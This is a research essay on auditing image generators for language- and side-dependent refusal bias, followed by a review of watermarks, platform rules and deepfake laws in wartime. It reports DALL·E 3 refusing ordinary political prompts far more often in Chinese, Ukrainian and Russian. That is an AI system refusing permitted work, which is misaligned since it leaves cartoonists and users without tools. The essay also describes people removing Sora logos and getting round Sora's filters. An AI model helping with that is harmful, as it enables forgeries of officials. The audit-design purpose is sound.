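A generator could draw a defence minister for an American cartoonist but refuse the same request from a Ukrainian one, and a test in English would not detect it. The best evidence comes from *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, a study of stereotypes in which Aleksandra Urman of the University of Zurich and colleagues also recorded what three commercial systems refused to draw.

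### Refusals in 15 languages

Urman's team wrote 280 short English prompts about everyday subjects, such as "a living room", with 20 in each of 14 areas, including politics, religion and policing. They submitted each prompt once without naming a country, and then in 31 pairings of a language and a place, such as "a living room in Italy" written in Italian. This produced 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. Native speakers checked and corrected the machine translations.

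Google's Imagen 4, tested in March 2026, refused nothing. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, tested that April, produced no image for 105 prompts, and the older DALL·E 3, tested in January 2025, produced none for 152. These totals are small, but DALL·E 3's refusals were almost all about politics and varied greatly by place:

| Language and place | Political requests refused by DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese, China | 72% |
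| Traditional Chinese, Taiwan | 66% |
| Ukrainian, Ukraine | 52% |
| Russian, Russia | 50% |
| English, in each of four countries | Under 17% |

GPT-Image-1.5 refused at most 20% of prompts in the areas where it refused most often (policing, immigration and politics), and it showed no major skew. So a gap like DALL·E 3's is avoidable, though the study can't show what OpenAI changed in the 15 months between the tests.

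Taiwan is a democracy, so extra caution about authoritarian states can't fully explain the pattern. DALL·E 3's refusals may have depended on the place, the language or both. The study mostly can't separate the two effects, because the language and the country usually changed together. Ukraine is a partial exception, since the team also asked about it in Russian. That pairing isn't among the four highest, so DALL·E 3 apparently refused fewer requests about Ukraine in Russian than in Ukrainian, but the difference may be small.

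The prompts described generic figures, such as an opposition politician, and named no real officials, so the results don't show how DALL·E 3 would have treated a particular general. Most of the refusals were probably mistakes, because the prompts described ordinary situations. But the study included no harmful prompts, so it can't show whether DALL·E 3 was also better at blocking forgeries in the languages where it refused most.

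The percentages also rest on only 20 political prompts per pairing. Any share of 20 prompts is a multiple of 5%, so 72% and 66% are probably shares of images. The team requested five images per prompt from DALL·E 3, or 100 per pairing. But repeated attempts at the same prompt tend to get the same result, so the evidence is closer to 20 observations than 100. If DALL·E 3 refused 14 of 20 prompts about China and 3 of 20 about an English-speaking country, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 1,000 tries. For Russia, with 10 refusals against 3, it would be about once in 25, which is weak evidence in a study with 31 pairings.

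### What happens to a prompt before the check

Many commercial generators use a language model to expand or translate a prompt before generating an image. People who use the ordinary websites usually can't see the rewritten prompt or turn off the rewriting. DALL·E 3 and Imagen returned every rewritten prompt in English, whatever language the user had written in, while GPT-Image-1.5 returned 52.6% of its rewritten prompts in languages other than English.

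Suppose a user asks in Ukrainian for a video of a brigadier telling his men to go home. A safety check that runs before the system rewrites the prompt in English has to work in Ukrainian. A check that runs afterwards may receive an English version in which the men seem to be finishing a tour of duty rather than deserting. The same system could therefore miss the forgery in one language and catch it in another, even if the check worked perfectly in English.

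Rewriting a prompt can also add details. DALL·E 3 turned a request for an opposition politician in Australia into a scene with the Sydney Opera House and a koala. Those additions were harmless, but if rewriting put a burning building behind a Ukrainian mayor, a violence filter might block the request because of a detail the user never mentioned.

For pictures of officials, the most important change in a rewritten prompt may be the style. When the team asked GPT-Image-1.5 for a lawyer in Finland, the rewritten prompt specified a "stylized illustration". A drawing of a minister is often allowed where a realistic picture is not, so changing the style can serve as a safe completion that the user isn't told about. If this happened more often in Hindi than in English, Hindi speakers would get fewer refusals but also fewer of the pictures they asked for, and a simple count of refusals would make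 the system look more permissive in Hindi.

Urman and colleagues isolated the effect of rewriting by giving the original and rewritten prompts to two downloadable image models that don't rewrite prompts. Stereotyped details, such as kangaroos for Australia and pubs for the United Kingdom, mostly appeared only with the rewritten versions. An auditor could do the same with a text filter, submitting both versions and checking whether it blocks only one. This works only if the company reveals the rewritten prompt. xAI stopped returning rewritten prompts around March 2026, before the team could test its system.

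### Building matched prompts

Research on chatbots offers a useful model for an audit. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote lawful political requests, such as for help organising a petition, and changed only the cities and the name of the government. Chatbots from Chinese companies refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. The lower refusal rate for invented places shows that the chatbots weren't simply reacting to any place name. An audit of image generators could use an invented army in the same way.

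The auditor starts with a scene, such as a general visiting a field hospital, and changes one feature at a time:

| Feature | Versions to compare | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Side | Commanders of two opposing armies, and an invented one | One army gets better protection or more freedom |
| Official | President, defence minister, regional commander | The system protects only famous people |
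| Language | English and the main languages of both sides | Users get different answers to the same request |
| Style | Ink drawing, photorealistic picture | The system treats caricature as forgery |
| Purpose | None given, satire, news, teaching | A claimed purpose unlocks a forgery, or makes no difference to a legitimate request |

Testing every combination would produce hundreds of versions of each scene. The auditor can vary most features one at a time, but should test every side in every language. For the war in Ukraine, that means requesting the scene with a Ukrainian general and with a Russian general, each in Ukrainian, Russian and English, for six versions in all. If the system refuses more requests for the Ukrainian general in all three languages, the cause is the subject. If it refuses more requests for both men in Ukrainian, the cause is the language.

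Native speakers should write some of the scenes in their own languages and translate them into English, because a set written entirely in English will contain the jokes and news stories that English speakers think of. They should also check details that could suggest a political side, such as whether the prompt uses "Kyiv" or "Kiev". If the audit uses machine translation, the translator may refuse the most dangerous prompts, which would leave out the requests on which the languages might differ most.

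Some systems look safe in a language only because they can't follow prompts in it. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) describes two image models that produced no unsafe pictures from Chinese prompts, because their pictures were damaged or unrelated to the request. Audits therefore need a few simple control prompts in each language, such as a request for a red bicycle against a wall. If a model can't produce the bicycle, its failure to produce fake images of generals is not evidence of a good safeguard.

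### Harmful and legitimate requests

For every language and army, the audit needs to measure both the share of harmful requests that the system allows and the share of legitimate requests that it refuses, because a single refusal rate doesn't separate these two errors.

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) found that dialect can make a text filter flag more harmless prompts or miss more harmful ones. One freely available filter flagged 15.6% of harmless image prompts in standard American English, but 43.8% of the same prompts in Chicano English. OpenAI's moderation service, given only the text, detected 31.9% of harmful prompts in standard German but 24.1% in Bavarian, and flagged harmless prompts at almost the same rate in both. An audit that counted only refusals would have made the service look less strict with Bavarian prompts, when it was missing more harmful requests. Kim and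 colleagues produced the dialect prompts with a language model and didn't have native speakers check them, so the exact gaps may differ for real users.

Whether a refusal is a mistake depends on the company's policy, so auditors should grade each system against its own rules. To compare companies, they also need some requests that every policy allows, such as an ink caricature of a minister, and some that every policy prohibits, such as a fake surrender that the user says they will post as real.

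### Testing equal treatment of two armies

For each army, the audit could include requests for a caricature of the commander as a fox, a realistic picture of him inspecting a bakery, a fake surrender and a fake declaration of victory. It should also include requests for scenes with both armies, such as General A's soldiers laying down their weapons in front of General B, and the reverse. The flattering requests matter because a system might block humiliating images of one side while allowing images of its false victories.

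Two commanders of equal rank may not be equally famous. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, tested 14 image models on celebrities, cartoon characters and logos. On average, the models refused the more popular subjects only 1.2 times as often as the less popular ones, but produced recognisable versions of them 1.7 times as often. If a generator's training data included few images of General B, it may accept a request to show him surrendering but draw a man who doesn't look like him. The auditor should record such results separately, and use several pairs of commanders, each matched by the number of captioned photographs online.

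Swapping the names can also change whether a request describes a real event. In March 2024, Makhortykh and Bareikytė ran the closest existing test of equal treatment, reported in *Generic visuality of war?* (2025). They asked the American generator Midjourney and the Russian generator Kandinsky for photographs of 41 Ukrainian cities and towns being attacked, occupied or liberated by either Russia or NATO. Midjourney refused nothing. Kandinsky blocked 49% of the prompts, including every one about a Russian attack, but it generated images of some NATO attacks.

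A system designed to avoid false news would have done the opposite, since Russia had attacked Ukrainian cities and NATO had not. An audit can avoid this complication by pairing two events that both happened or two that didn't.

Makhortykh and Bareikytė had also planned to include Ukraine as one of the forces, but they left it out because Kandinsky refused prompts containing the word "Ukraine". Counting those prompts, a third of the planned total, as refusals would have raised the rate from 49% to about 66%. Auditors should keep such prompts in the results, because the most heavily blocked subjects are the most important to report.

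An unequal result can be fair. One general may have joined an opt-out list or given consent, which outsiders usually can't see. The auditor should ask the company to explain the gap before calling it bias.

### Recording and grading the answers

Generators can fail to deliver a picture without openly refusing. In Liu and colleagues' test, 23% of the Chinese-language answers to political requests were deflections, such as suggesting official channels, compared with 2% in English. Google's Nano Banana 2 sometimes returned text instead of a picture for prompts about race and religion, according to *IMPLICIT-Bench*. The auditor should therefore put every answer into one of these groups:

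- an explicit refusal;
- text instead of a picture;
- a safer substitute, such as a drawing or an invented officer;
- a picture that doesn't show the requested person or scene;
- the picture as requested;
- a technical error.

Auditors should retry a prompt after a technical error instead of counting the error as a refusal. Hoag and colleagues distinguished the two using the error codes that companies send to developers.

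The same prompt may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If a system refuses a prompt 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, a forger who tries five times has a 41% chance of getting the image. A study that counts a prompt as refused only after five failures would report a 59% refusal rate, although a teacher who tries once has a 90% chance of refusal. Urman's team retried refused prompts up to five times, so users who tried only once may have met more refusals than the published rates suggest. An audit should report the refusal rate on the first attempt for legitimate requests and the success rate within five attempts for harmful ones.

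AI graders can sort thousands of pictures, but they make mistakes. Hoag and colleagues tested 14 of them on whether a picture contained a recognisable celebrity, character or logo. The one they chose was right 67.7% of the time, while answering "no" to every picture would have been right 53.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues reached 91.8% by telling the grader exactly what to look for, but that figure covers only risky images, so it doesn't measure how often the grader raises false alarms.

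A weak grader can make a generator appear to depict one army's officials more readily than another's when it doesn't. Suppose the generator produces a good likeness in half of its pictures of each army's general, and the grader recognises 90% of the likenesses of the famous general but only 60% of those of the obscure one. The audit would report likenesses in 45% of the famous general's pictures and 30% of the obscure general's.

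People who know the officials should grade a random sample in each language without seeing the AI grader's grades, because a grader that agrees well with humans in English may still miss a polite evasion in Urdu. Liu and colleagues compared their AI reviewers with human coders on 480 answers and found agreement of 0.94, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, they had not yet resolved the AI reviewers' disagreements over the Chinese-language answers, where deflection was most common.

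### How many prompts the audit needs

Suppose the auditor wants to detect a system that refuses 10% of legitimate requests in one language and 20% in another. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. For two separate groups of prompts, the number needed in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

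Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. With rates of 0.10 and 0.20, the result is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 prompts per group. Detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 15% would take nearly 700 prompts per group. With only 20 per group, as in the political part of Urman's study, the audit could reliably detect only an increase from 10% to about 50%.

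The prompts have to be independent. Ten prompts that put different generals' names into the same hospital scene are not independent, because a filter that blocks hospital scenes will refuse them all. Repeating each prompt five times shows how consistent the system is, but it doesn't provide five times as much evidence. Money for more requests is usually better spent on new scenes.

An audit that tested 200 legitimate and 200 harmful scenes, each with two generals and in three languages, would need 2,400 prompts. A small team could manage that using a developer service, though writing the 400 scenes would take much longer than submitting the prompts.

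Matched prompts can make the test more sensitive. Suppose the auditor submits 200 legitimate requests about General A and the same 200 about General B, with these invented results:

| | B allowed | B refused |
|---|---|---|
| A allowed | 150 | 8 |
| A refused | 22 | 20 |

The system refused 21% of the requests about A and 14% of those about B. McNemar's test, which OpenAI used to compare its image models, leaves out the 170 pairs with the same answer and analyzes the other 30. In 22 of those, the system refused only the request about A. If the system treated the two men equally, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.6% of the time. A test that ignored the pairing would put that figure at about 6.5%, and the auditor might wrongly dismiss the gap.

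Testing more languages produces more false alarms. Urman's study has 434 combinations of a pairing and a subject area. Comparing each with English at the usual 5% threshold would make about 22 look significant even if the system treated them all equally. Holm's method corrects for this by starting with the smallest probability and requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. With five languages, the smallest must be below 1%, the next below 1.25%, and so on until one fails. The 1.6% result above would not count if it were the smallest of the five. The auditor should choose a few main comparisons in advance and treat any other gaps as leads for the next audit.

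A tiny audit would almost never find a gap even if one existed, so failing to find one doesn't prove equal treatment. The auditor should decide how large a gap is tolerable and test whether the data rule out anything larger. Liu and colleagues used a limit of 10 percentage points when they compared foreign and invented places. If the 30 mismatched pairs above had split 15 to 15, the audit could have ruled out a gap of more than five points in either direction.

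### Whether existing benchmarks fit

*T2I-RiskyPrompt*, the collection by Zhang and colleagues, is a poor source of prompts for this audit. It counts political criticism as a risk, and 32% of the examples in its "Political Metaphor" category involve satirical or exaggerated pictures of leaders. Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Joe Biden account for 19% of the "Political Figures" category, and the most common names also include Hitler, Stalin and Abraham Lincoln.

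Zhang's team also selected prompts in a way that favours famous people. They removed any prompt that didn't produce the intended risky picture in two image models, so a prompt naming an obscure brigadier whom the models couldn't draw would probably have dropped out. The categories are still useful as a checklist, since an auditor who has written only prompts about surrenders and ceasefires might notice that weapons, blood and political symbols are missing.

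Urman's prompts are a better starting point for comparing languages, because native speakers checked them, but they would need to include named officials and harmful requests. Hoag's benchmark has a good method for comparing a named person with a description of the same person. It found similar average refusal rates for Eastern and Western subjects, but an average over 14 models can hide opposite biases in two of them. It also tested celebrities and brands, not generals, and didn't compare languages.

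### Who should run the audit

A company can see which check blocked each request, so it should run these tests before every release. It shouldn't be the only auditor, because it has an interest in a good result and may train the system on its own test prompts. A government at war would be an even worse auditor. The most credible auditor would be a university or a network of fact-checkers that includes speakers from both sides and takes money from neither government.

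Outside auditors need written permission to submit harmful requests, or the company may suspend their accounts during the audit. They also need the rewritten prompts, the exact model version, and error codes that identify which check blocked a request. The consumer app may behave differently from the model reached through developer access, so auditors should also repeat a sample of the prompts in the app, using accounts in the countries concerned where the service is available.

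The harmful half of the audit's prompts will produce forgeries if the safeguards fail. Auditors should keep these files offline, add a visible mark after grading and delete them when the results are final. They can reduce the danger further by using outdated scenes, such as a general ordering a retreat from a town his army left years ago. They still need a few current scenes, because a system with access to the news might correctly treat an old event as less dangerous.

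Researchers have made different choices about what to publish. Urman and colleagues released their prompts, rewritten prompts and code but not the images. Kim and colleagues also withheld their images but released all their prompts, including the harmful ones. More caution makes sense when an audit involves officials in a war. The auditors could publish the legitimate prompts, the templates and the full table of results, and share the harmful prompts only with the company and vetted researchers. If a generator produces a forged order in one language but refuses in others, the auditors should tell the company and give it a set period to fix the problem before they name the language.

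Keeping some prompts secret prevents the company from training on them before the next audit, but it also makes the work harder for outsiders to check. The auditors can publish a digital fingerprint of the hidden set before they start, which would later prove that they hadn't swapped the prompts to get more striking results.

### When to repeat it

Audit results go out of date when the system or the war changes. Makhortykh and Bareikytė point out that a city in their prompts could change hands, which might alter how a generator depicts it. A request to show General A entering a town may describe an invented event in March that has actually happened by April. The auditors should therefore retest after a new model or policy, the outbreak of fighting, a ceasefire or a change of commander.

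In each new round, auditors should keep about half of the old scenes, so that they can measure change on identical prompts, and replace the rest with scenes about current events and new officials. They should also check whether recent news has changed the correct answer to any of the old prompts.

Between full audits, a monthly check with 50 legitimate prompts in each language would be cheap. It would reliably detect only a large change, such as a rise in refusals from 10% to about a third, but a badly configured filter could easily cause one. If nobody noticed the problem until the next full audit a year later, a country's cartoonists could be without a working tool for most of a war.

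## Labels, takedowns and the law after release

Once someone has saved a forgery, the company whose generator made it can only help other people recognise it. Platforms can label the file, stop paying the person who posted it or take it down. Governments can order platforms to act.

### What each mark records

Many generator companies attach a signed record to each file under an industry standard called C2PA. The record can show which program made the picture, when it was made and any later edits, and the signature exposes tampering. Anyone with a compatible viewer can read the record. But it is metadata, stored alongside the pixels, so a screenshot creates a new file without it, and many platforms strip metadata from uploads.

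An invisible watermark changes an image's pixels in a pattern that people can't see but software can detect. OpenAI now adds SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, to images from ChatGPT and its developer service, alongside C2PA metadata. SynthID usually survives a screenshot because the copy has almost the same pixels. This is why AFP could still find it in the fake pictures of Epstein and Mamdani that had spread on X.

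OpenAI put a visible watermark on every Sora video at launch. It also maintained search tools that could trace a video or its audio back to Sora, according to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025). These tools can work on a copy that has lost its labels, but only OpenAI can use them.

| Mark | What it records | Who can read it | After a screenshot or re-upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA metadata | Program, time and edits | Anyone with a compatible viewer | Lost in a screenshot, often lost in a re-upload |
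| SynthID | That an AI tool made or edited the file | Anyone with access to a detector | Usually survives |
| Visible mark | A logo or short notice | Anyone | Survives unless someone crops or covers it |
| Company's own search | A match with a file it generated | Only the company | Probably still works |

A missing mark doesn't prove that an image or video is real, because many tools don't add marks and people can remove the ones that others add. Marks from image generators also don't help identify the fakes of Indian generals in which forgers kept real footage and replaced the words, because only the voice tool could have marked those.

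An AI watermark doesn't prove that a scene is false. If a reporter asks an AI tool to brighten a genuine photograph of a bombed hospital, the result may carry a watermark. An official could then deny the bombing by citing the watermark as evidence that the photograph is fake, which would add to the liar's dividend.

A defence ministry could instead sign its genuine videos with C2PA, and people could treat an unsigned announcement with suspicion. This would work against fakes made with any tool, including tools that add no marks. But a real video also loses its signature in a screenshot, and soldiers who receive it on a messaging app are unlikely to look for the original.

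### Fake soldiers with the Sora logo

In November 2025, as Russian troops besieged Pokrovsk, videos of weeping Ukrainian soldiers spread across social media. For GADMO's *Weeping soldiers, allegations of desertion* (2026), AFP's fact-checkers examined more than 70 accounts that shared such material in German, French, Polish and Slovak. Most of the supposed phone footage appeared to come from Sora 2, and some clips still had the Sora logo. In others, someone had covered the logo with text or removed it with a free online tool. Tutorials on how to do this were easy to find, especially in Russian.

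TikTok told AFP that it had deleted accounts that appeared to be behind the videos. By then, some had more than 300,000 likes and several million views.

The Sora logo didn't stop people from sharing the clips. It is harder to tell how many believed them. One fake soldier had the face of Alexei Gubanov, a Russian YouTuber in exile, who said that many people thought it was him. This is one man's impression, and we don't know whether those viewers saw a logo. But someone who has never heard of Sora has no reason to read a brand name as a warning.

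Experiments with clearer warnings also give mixed results. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or moral transgression. Across three experiments with 673 participants, most of those who were warned still let the confession influence their judgment of the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning. The framing of the task may explain part of the effect. Even so, this is the most relevant experiment for the false confessions that forgers attribute to generals.

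Labels can affect sharing more strongly. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook, Adam Bear and colleagues asked people which news headlines they would share. Without warnings, participants said they would share 29.8% of the false headlines. When the researchers marked some of the false headlines as false, participants said they would share 16.1% of those, but 36.2% of the unmarked false ones. People apparently took the missing warning as a sign that someone had checked the story.

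That side effect could be large in a war, because most false material isn't made with AI. GADMO cites figures from the European fact-checking network EDMO showing that 252 of 1,605 fact-checks in December 2025, or 16%, involved AI. A perfect system of AI labels would have left the other 84% unmarked.

The wording of a label matters too. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief in both true and false headlines, but its effect was a third the size of a "false" label's. If the same holds for video, a platform that knows a clip is forged should label it "General Dwivedi did not say this" instead of "Made with AI".

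### X's rule on payments

X lets some users earn money from their posts, so a fake of a burning city can be profitable. This incentive is older than the current generators. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* lists payment for viral posts among the reasons false claims spread at the start of the Israel-Hamas war in 2023.

On 3 March 2026, four days into the Iran war, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that users would lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days if they posted AI-generated videos of an armed conflict without disclosing the use of AI. Repeat offenders would lose it permanently. This was X's first rule requiring any disclosure of AI, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators*.

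X's rule was narrow. It stopped payments for unlabelled AI-generated war footage but still let people share it, as 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* (2026) pointed out. It covered videos but not still images, and it may not have covered a fake video of a general at a desk admitting to losses, because that isn't obviously a video "of an armed conflict".

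X said it would find violations through Community Notes, metadata and other signals from AI tools, according to TheWrap's *X Bans Creators From Posting AI Videos of ‘Armed Conflict’*. Metadata is easy to lose, and notes take time to appear because volunteers who often disagree must first rate them helpful. A mistaken note could also cost a photographer the income from a genuine video.

Most of what we know about enforcement comes from X itself. On 4 March, Bier wrote that X had found a man in Pakistan running 31 accounts that posted AI war videos (The Express Tribune, *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos*, 2026). All 31 were hacked accounts, renamed "Iran War Monitor" or something similar the day before the war began. According to The Times of Israel's *X cracks down on AI-generated war footage as Iran misinformation runs rampant*, X also removed a group of "IDF Girl"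 accounts run from Pakistan, and Bier said that nearly everyone behind such fakes wanted money and had no apparent political motive.

Outside evidence partly supports the focus on money. Alexios Mantzarlis of the newsletter Indicator collected X accounts that had received a Community Note for misleading war footage. All of them had the blue tick that X requires before it pays an account, according to *X and Trump admin decide fact-checking is good, actually*. One belonged to the businessman Grant Cardone, who had posted an AI video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa on fire and ignored Bier's invitation to label it.

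The rule had little visible effect in its first two weeks. Arab News' *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (2026) reported that AI videos of captured American soldiers and burning embassies were still spreading in mid-March. The researcher Joseph Bodnar saw no sign that the rule had deterred creators. Daily Sabah reported that he pointed to an AI clip of a "nuclear-capable" Iranian strike, posted by an account eligible for payment, that drew more views than Bier's announcement. X did not respond when AFP asked how many accounts had lost their income. Without that number, or a count of fakes before and after the rule, nobody outside X can tell whether the rule worked.

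X has since replaced the revenue-sharing programme with a scheme that rewards original posts, and creators stopped earning under the old programme after 7 September, according to Moon (2026) in *X is replacing revenue sharing with a new original content rewards program*. Pavithran reports in *New rules revealed* that applicants for the new scheme need at least 5 million views in three months. Pavithran describes the penalty for conflict videos as a suspension from the old programme, so it is unclear whether the penalty applies to the new scheme. The new scheme still pays by views, and a video of a fabricated airstrike could pass as original work.

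### The law in four places

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act says that companies providing generators must add a machine-readable mark to the output, and that anyone using a generator professionally must tell viewers when a deepfake is artificial. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. The maximum fine is generally €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

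The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the article, adopted that July, list a generated politician giving a speech as an example of a deepfake, whether or not the user means to deceive anyone. An invisible watermark doesn't fulfil the user's duty, because viewers have to be able to notice the disclosure without special tools. A voluntary code of practice offers free icons for this purpose, including one for deepfakes, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary code of practice to help label content*.

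The maker of an evidently satirical deepfake must still disclose it, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the joke. This avoids the problem that helped defeat California's law, whose disclaimer would have filled the screen. However, the Commission interprets "evidently" strictly. If the audience might be unsure whether a clip is satire, or if the clip also serves to inform, the ordinary duty applies. The maker has to consider the audience they can reasonably foresee, including children and older people, but not everyone who might see a copy that a stranger reposts.

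The article leaves two large gaps in wartime. People who make deepfakes for purely personal reasons don't have to label them, even if they post them on social media. Someone who regularly earns money from them counts as a professional, so many of X's paid creators would have to label their deepfakes, but an unpaid propagandist might not. The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army could probably make an unlabelled deepfake of an enemy commander without breaching the Act.

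India relies more on takedowns. The amended Information Technology Rules, in force since 20 February 2026, cover synthetic audio and video that seem real and depict a person or event. Companies that offer generators must block depictions likely to deceive people about what someone said or did. Other realistic synthetic content needs a prominent label and, where feasible, permanent metadata. Large platforms must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and check the answers. Platforms have three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after a court or the government notifies them. The limit is two hours for some complaints from individuals, including those about impersonation.

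China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Generators must add metadata, and realistic videos also need a visible notice at the start. Platforms must check uploads for this metadata and tell viewers whether a file is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated. Users can ask a generator's provider for a copy without the visible notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months. Separate rules from 2023 forbid using such tools to spread fake news or harm the nation's image, and require consent for editing someone's face or voice.

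Russia, which is at war, has relied since March 2022 on criminal laws that apply whether or not AI was used. Article 207.3 of its Criminal Code punishes spreading knowingly false information about the armed forces with up to 15 years in prison in the gravest cases. Discrediting the armed forces is a separate offence, usually punished with a fine the first time and possibly with prison if repeated.

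Suppose a satirical website in each place publishes a photorealistic video of the country's defence minister unveiling a cardboard tank and boasting that it came in under budget.

| Place | Label | Room for satire | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Required, but can be discreet | Yes, if the joke is evident | Stays up with a small notice |
| India | Required and prominent | No specific exception | Stays up unless the minister or government objects, then probably comes down within hours |
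| China | Required at the start and in metadata | Almost none for senior officials | Removed, if a generator makes it at all |
| Russia | No defence to either offence | Almost none about the war | Removed, and the maker risks prosecution |

In Europe, the kind of label required depends on whether the tank is obviously cardboard. If the minister calmly presented a real-looking tank and admitted that it couldn't fire, viewers might take the clip for news, and the website would need an ordinary label. In Russia, a label could hurt the satirist, because it would help a prosecutor show that he knew the scene was false.

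### When a government decides what is fake

The most obvious danger of these laws is that a government can use them to punish true statements. In July 2022, a Moscow court sentenced Alexei Gorinov, a local councillor, to seven years in prison under Article 207.3. He had said, truthfully, that children were dying in Ukraine, during a council meeting about a children's drawing contest. A deepfake law would give the same prosecutors another charge to use against people who publish genuine footage.

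India's courts are much more independent, but a three-hour deadline leaves no time to use them. During the fighting in May 2025, X said that the Indian government had ordered it to block more than 8,000 accounts, usually without specifying which posts broke the law. A platform that refuses such an order risks losing its legal protection for what users post, so it will usually comply before challenging the order. In September 2024, the Bombay High Court struck down a rule that would have let a government unit flag reports about the government's own business as fake. The comedian Kunal Kamra had challenged the rule, but the case took well over a year.

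If Indian officials had declared the July 2026 clips of men in unmarked uniforms deepfakes and ordered them removed, nobody could have determined within three hours whether one of the men was a real soldier.

The case for speed is still strong, because a platform that waits for a court will act too late to stop a fake ceasefire announcement. But few forgeries are that urgent, so a law could reserve the shortest deadline for realistic clips of a named official giving an order or announcing a surrender or ceasefire, if that official's office denies them. A false confession about lost aircraft is embarrassing, but the government has time to publish the original footage, as India's press office often does.

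Even that narrow rule needs safeguards, because a ministry may claim that a real leaked order is fake. The platform should limit the clip's spread at first instead of deleting it, and keep a copy. A body outside the government should review the decision within a day or so, and the platform should publish the government's request. These safeguards would be less useful in a country like Russia, where the government can punish the platform or the reviewers.

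### Blocking by location

A generator company can refuse a request in one country and allow it in another. In January 2026, after people had used Grok to undress women and children in pictures, X announced that it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that X also stopped the Grok account from editing images to show real people in such clothing, for users in every country. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok.

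A company could similarly stop users in a war zone from making realistic pictures of officials, but this would do very little about forgeries because forgers don't need to be near the war. The 31 "Iran War Monitor" accounts were run from Pakistan, and the person who posted the fake footage of Haifa was in the Philippines. The restriction would be easy to explain to the governments concerned, and satirists elsewhere could carry on working. But blocking users in Ukraine would stop a cartoonist in Kyiv, while a forger in another country could still impersonate the Ukrainian army chief.

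Users can also hide their location. Sora 2 had not officially launched in Europe when the videos of fake soldiers spread there, but many Europeans used technical workarounds to access it, according to GADMO.

A company that restricts pictures of an official should therefore do so for users everywhere. Location can still help the company decide where to add reviewers or which languages to test.

Platforms can make better use of location because they know roughly where viewers are. In May 2025, X said it would withhold the accounts India had named, but only within India. A platform could also restrict a video of a forged order in the country where troops might obey it, while leaving it available to researchers abroad. But the same tool can hide genuine footage from the people it concerns most, and people can still send either kind of video across the border on messaging apps.

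Following local law everywhere would also give the most repressive governments the most influence. Grok's restriction applied "where it's illegal", which is a defensible test for sexualised pictures of real people. Under the same test, a company operating in Russia might have to refuse an honest reconstruction of a Russian war crime.

### What downloadable models change

Someone who runs a model on their own computer can avoid nearly all of these measures. Stable Diffusion's original code added an invisible watermark in a step that users could delete. A clip made this way never passes through a company's servers, so there are no company records to search, no account to suspend and no location to block.

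The EU's rules address only part of this problem. According to the European Commission, a free, open-source generator must mark its output like any other, but someone who publishes only a component, such as a bare model, has no duty to add marks. That duty falls on whoever builds the model into a working program. The threat of a fine is unlikely to deter a forger who assembles the program at home and removes the watermark.

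Measures that don't depend on the generator, such as takedowns, payment rules and signed official videos, still work.

Refusals by the main providers are also still useful, because many people use whichever tool is easiest. Most of the fake videos of soldiers at the front seem to have come from Sora 2, even though downloadable video models already existed. People learned to remove Sora's watermark and get around its filters instead of setting up their own generator, perhaps partly because Sora's videos looked better. That advantage has shrunk now that downloadable models such as LTX 2.3 can also fool viewers.

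How much refusals reduce forgeries depends on how many blocked users switch to downloadable models. Suppose, for illustration, that people attempt 100 forgeries of officials, 90 with online services and 10 with downloadable models. If the services start refusing 95% of the attempts they receive, they block about 86 and miss about four. If a third of the blocked users then switch to a downloadable model, they produce about 29 forgeries, and the total falls from 100 to about 43. If all of them switch, the refusals only delay the forgeries.

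Users who want a quick payment from X may well give up when a service refuses, and so may someone who is angry after watching the news. Refusals may have only a limited effect, however, since another AI-generated Ukrainian soldier spread widely on Facebook in May 2026, the month after Sora closed. An intelligence service is the least likely to give up, because it can afford its own hardware and has the strongest motive to forge an order from an enemy general.
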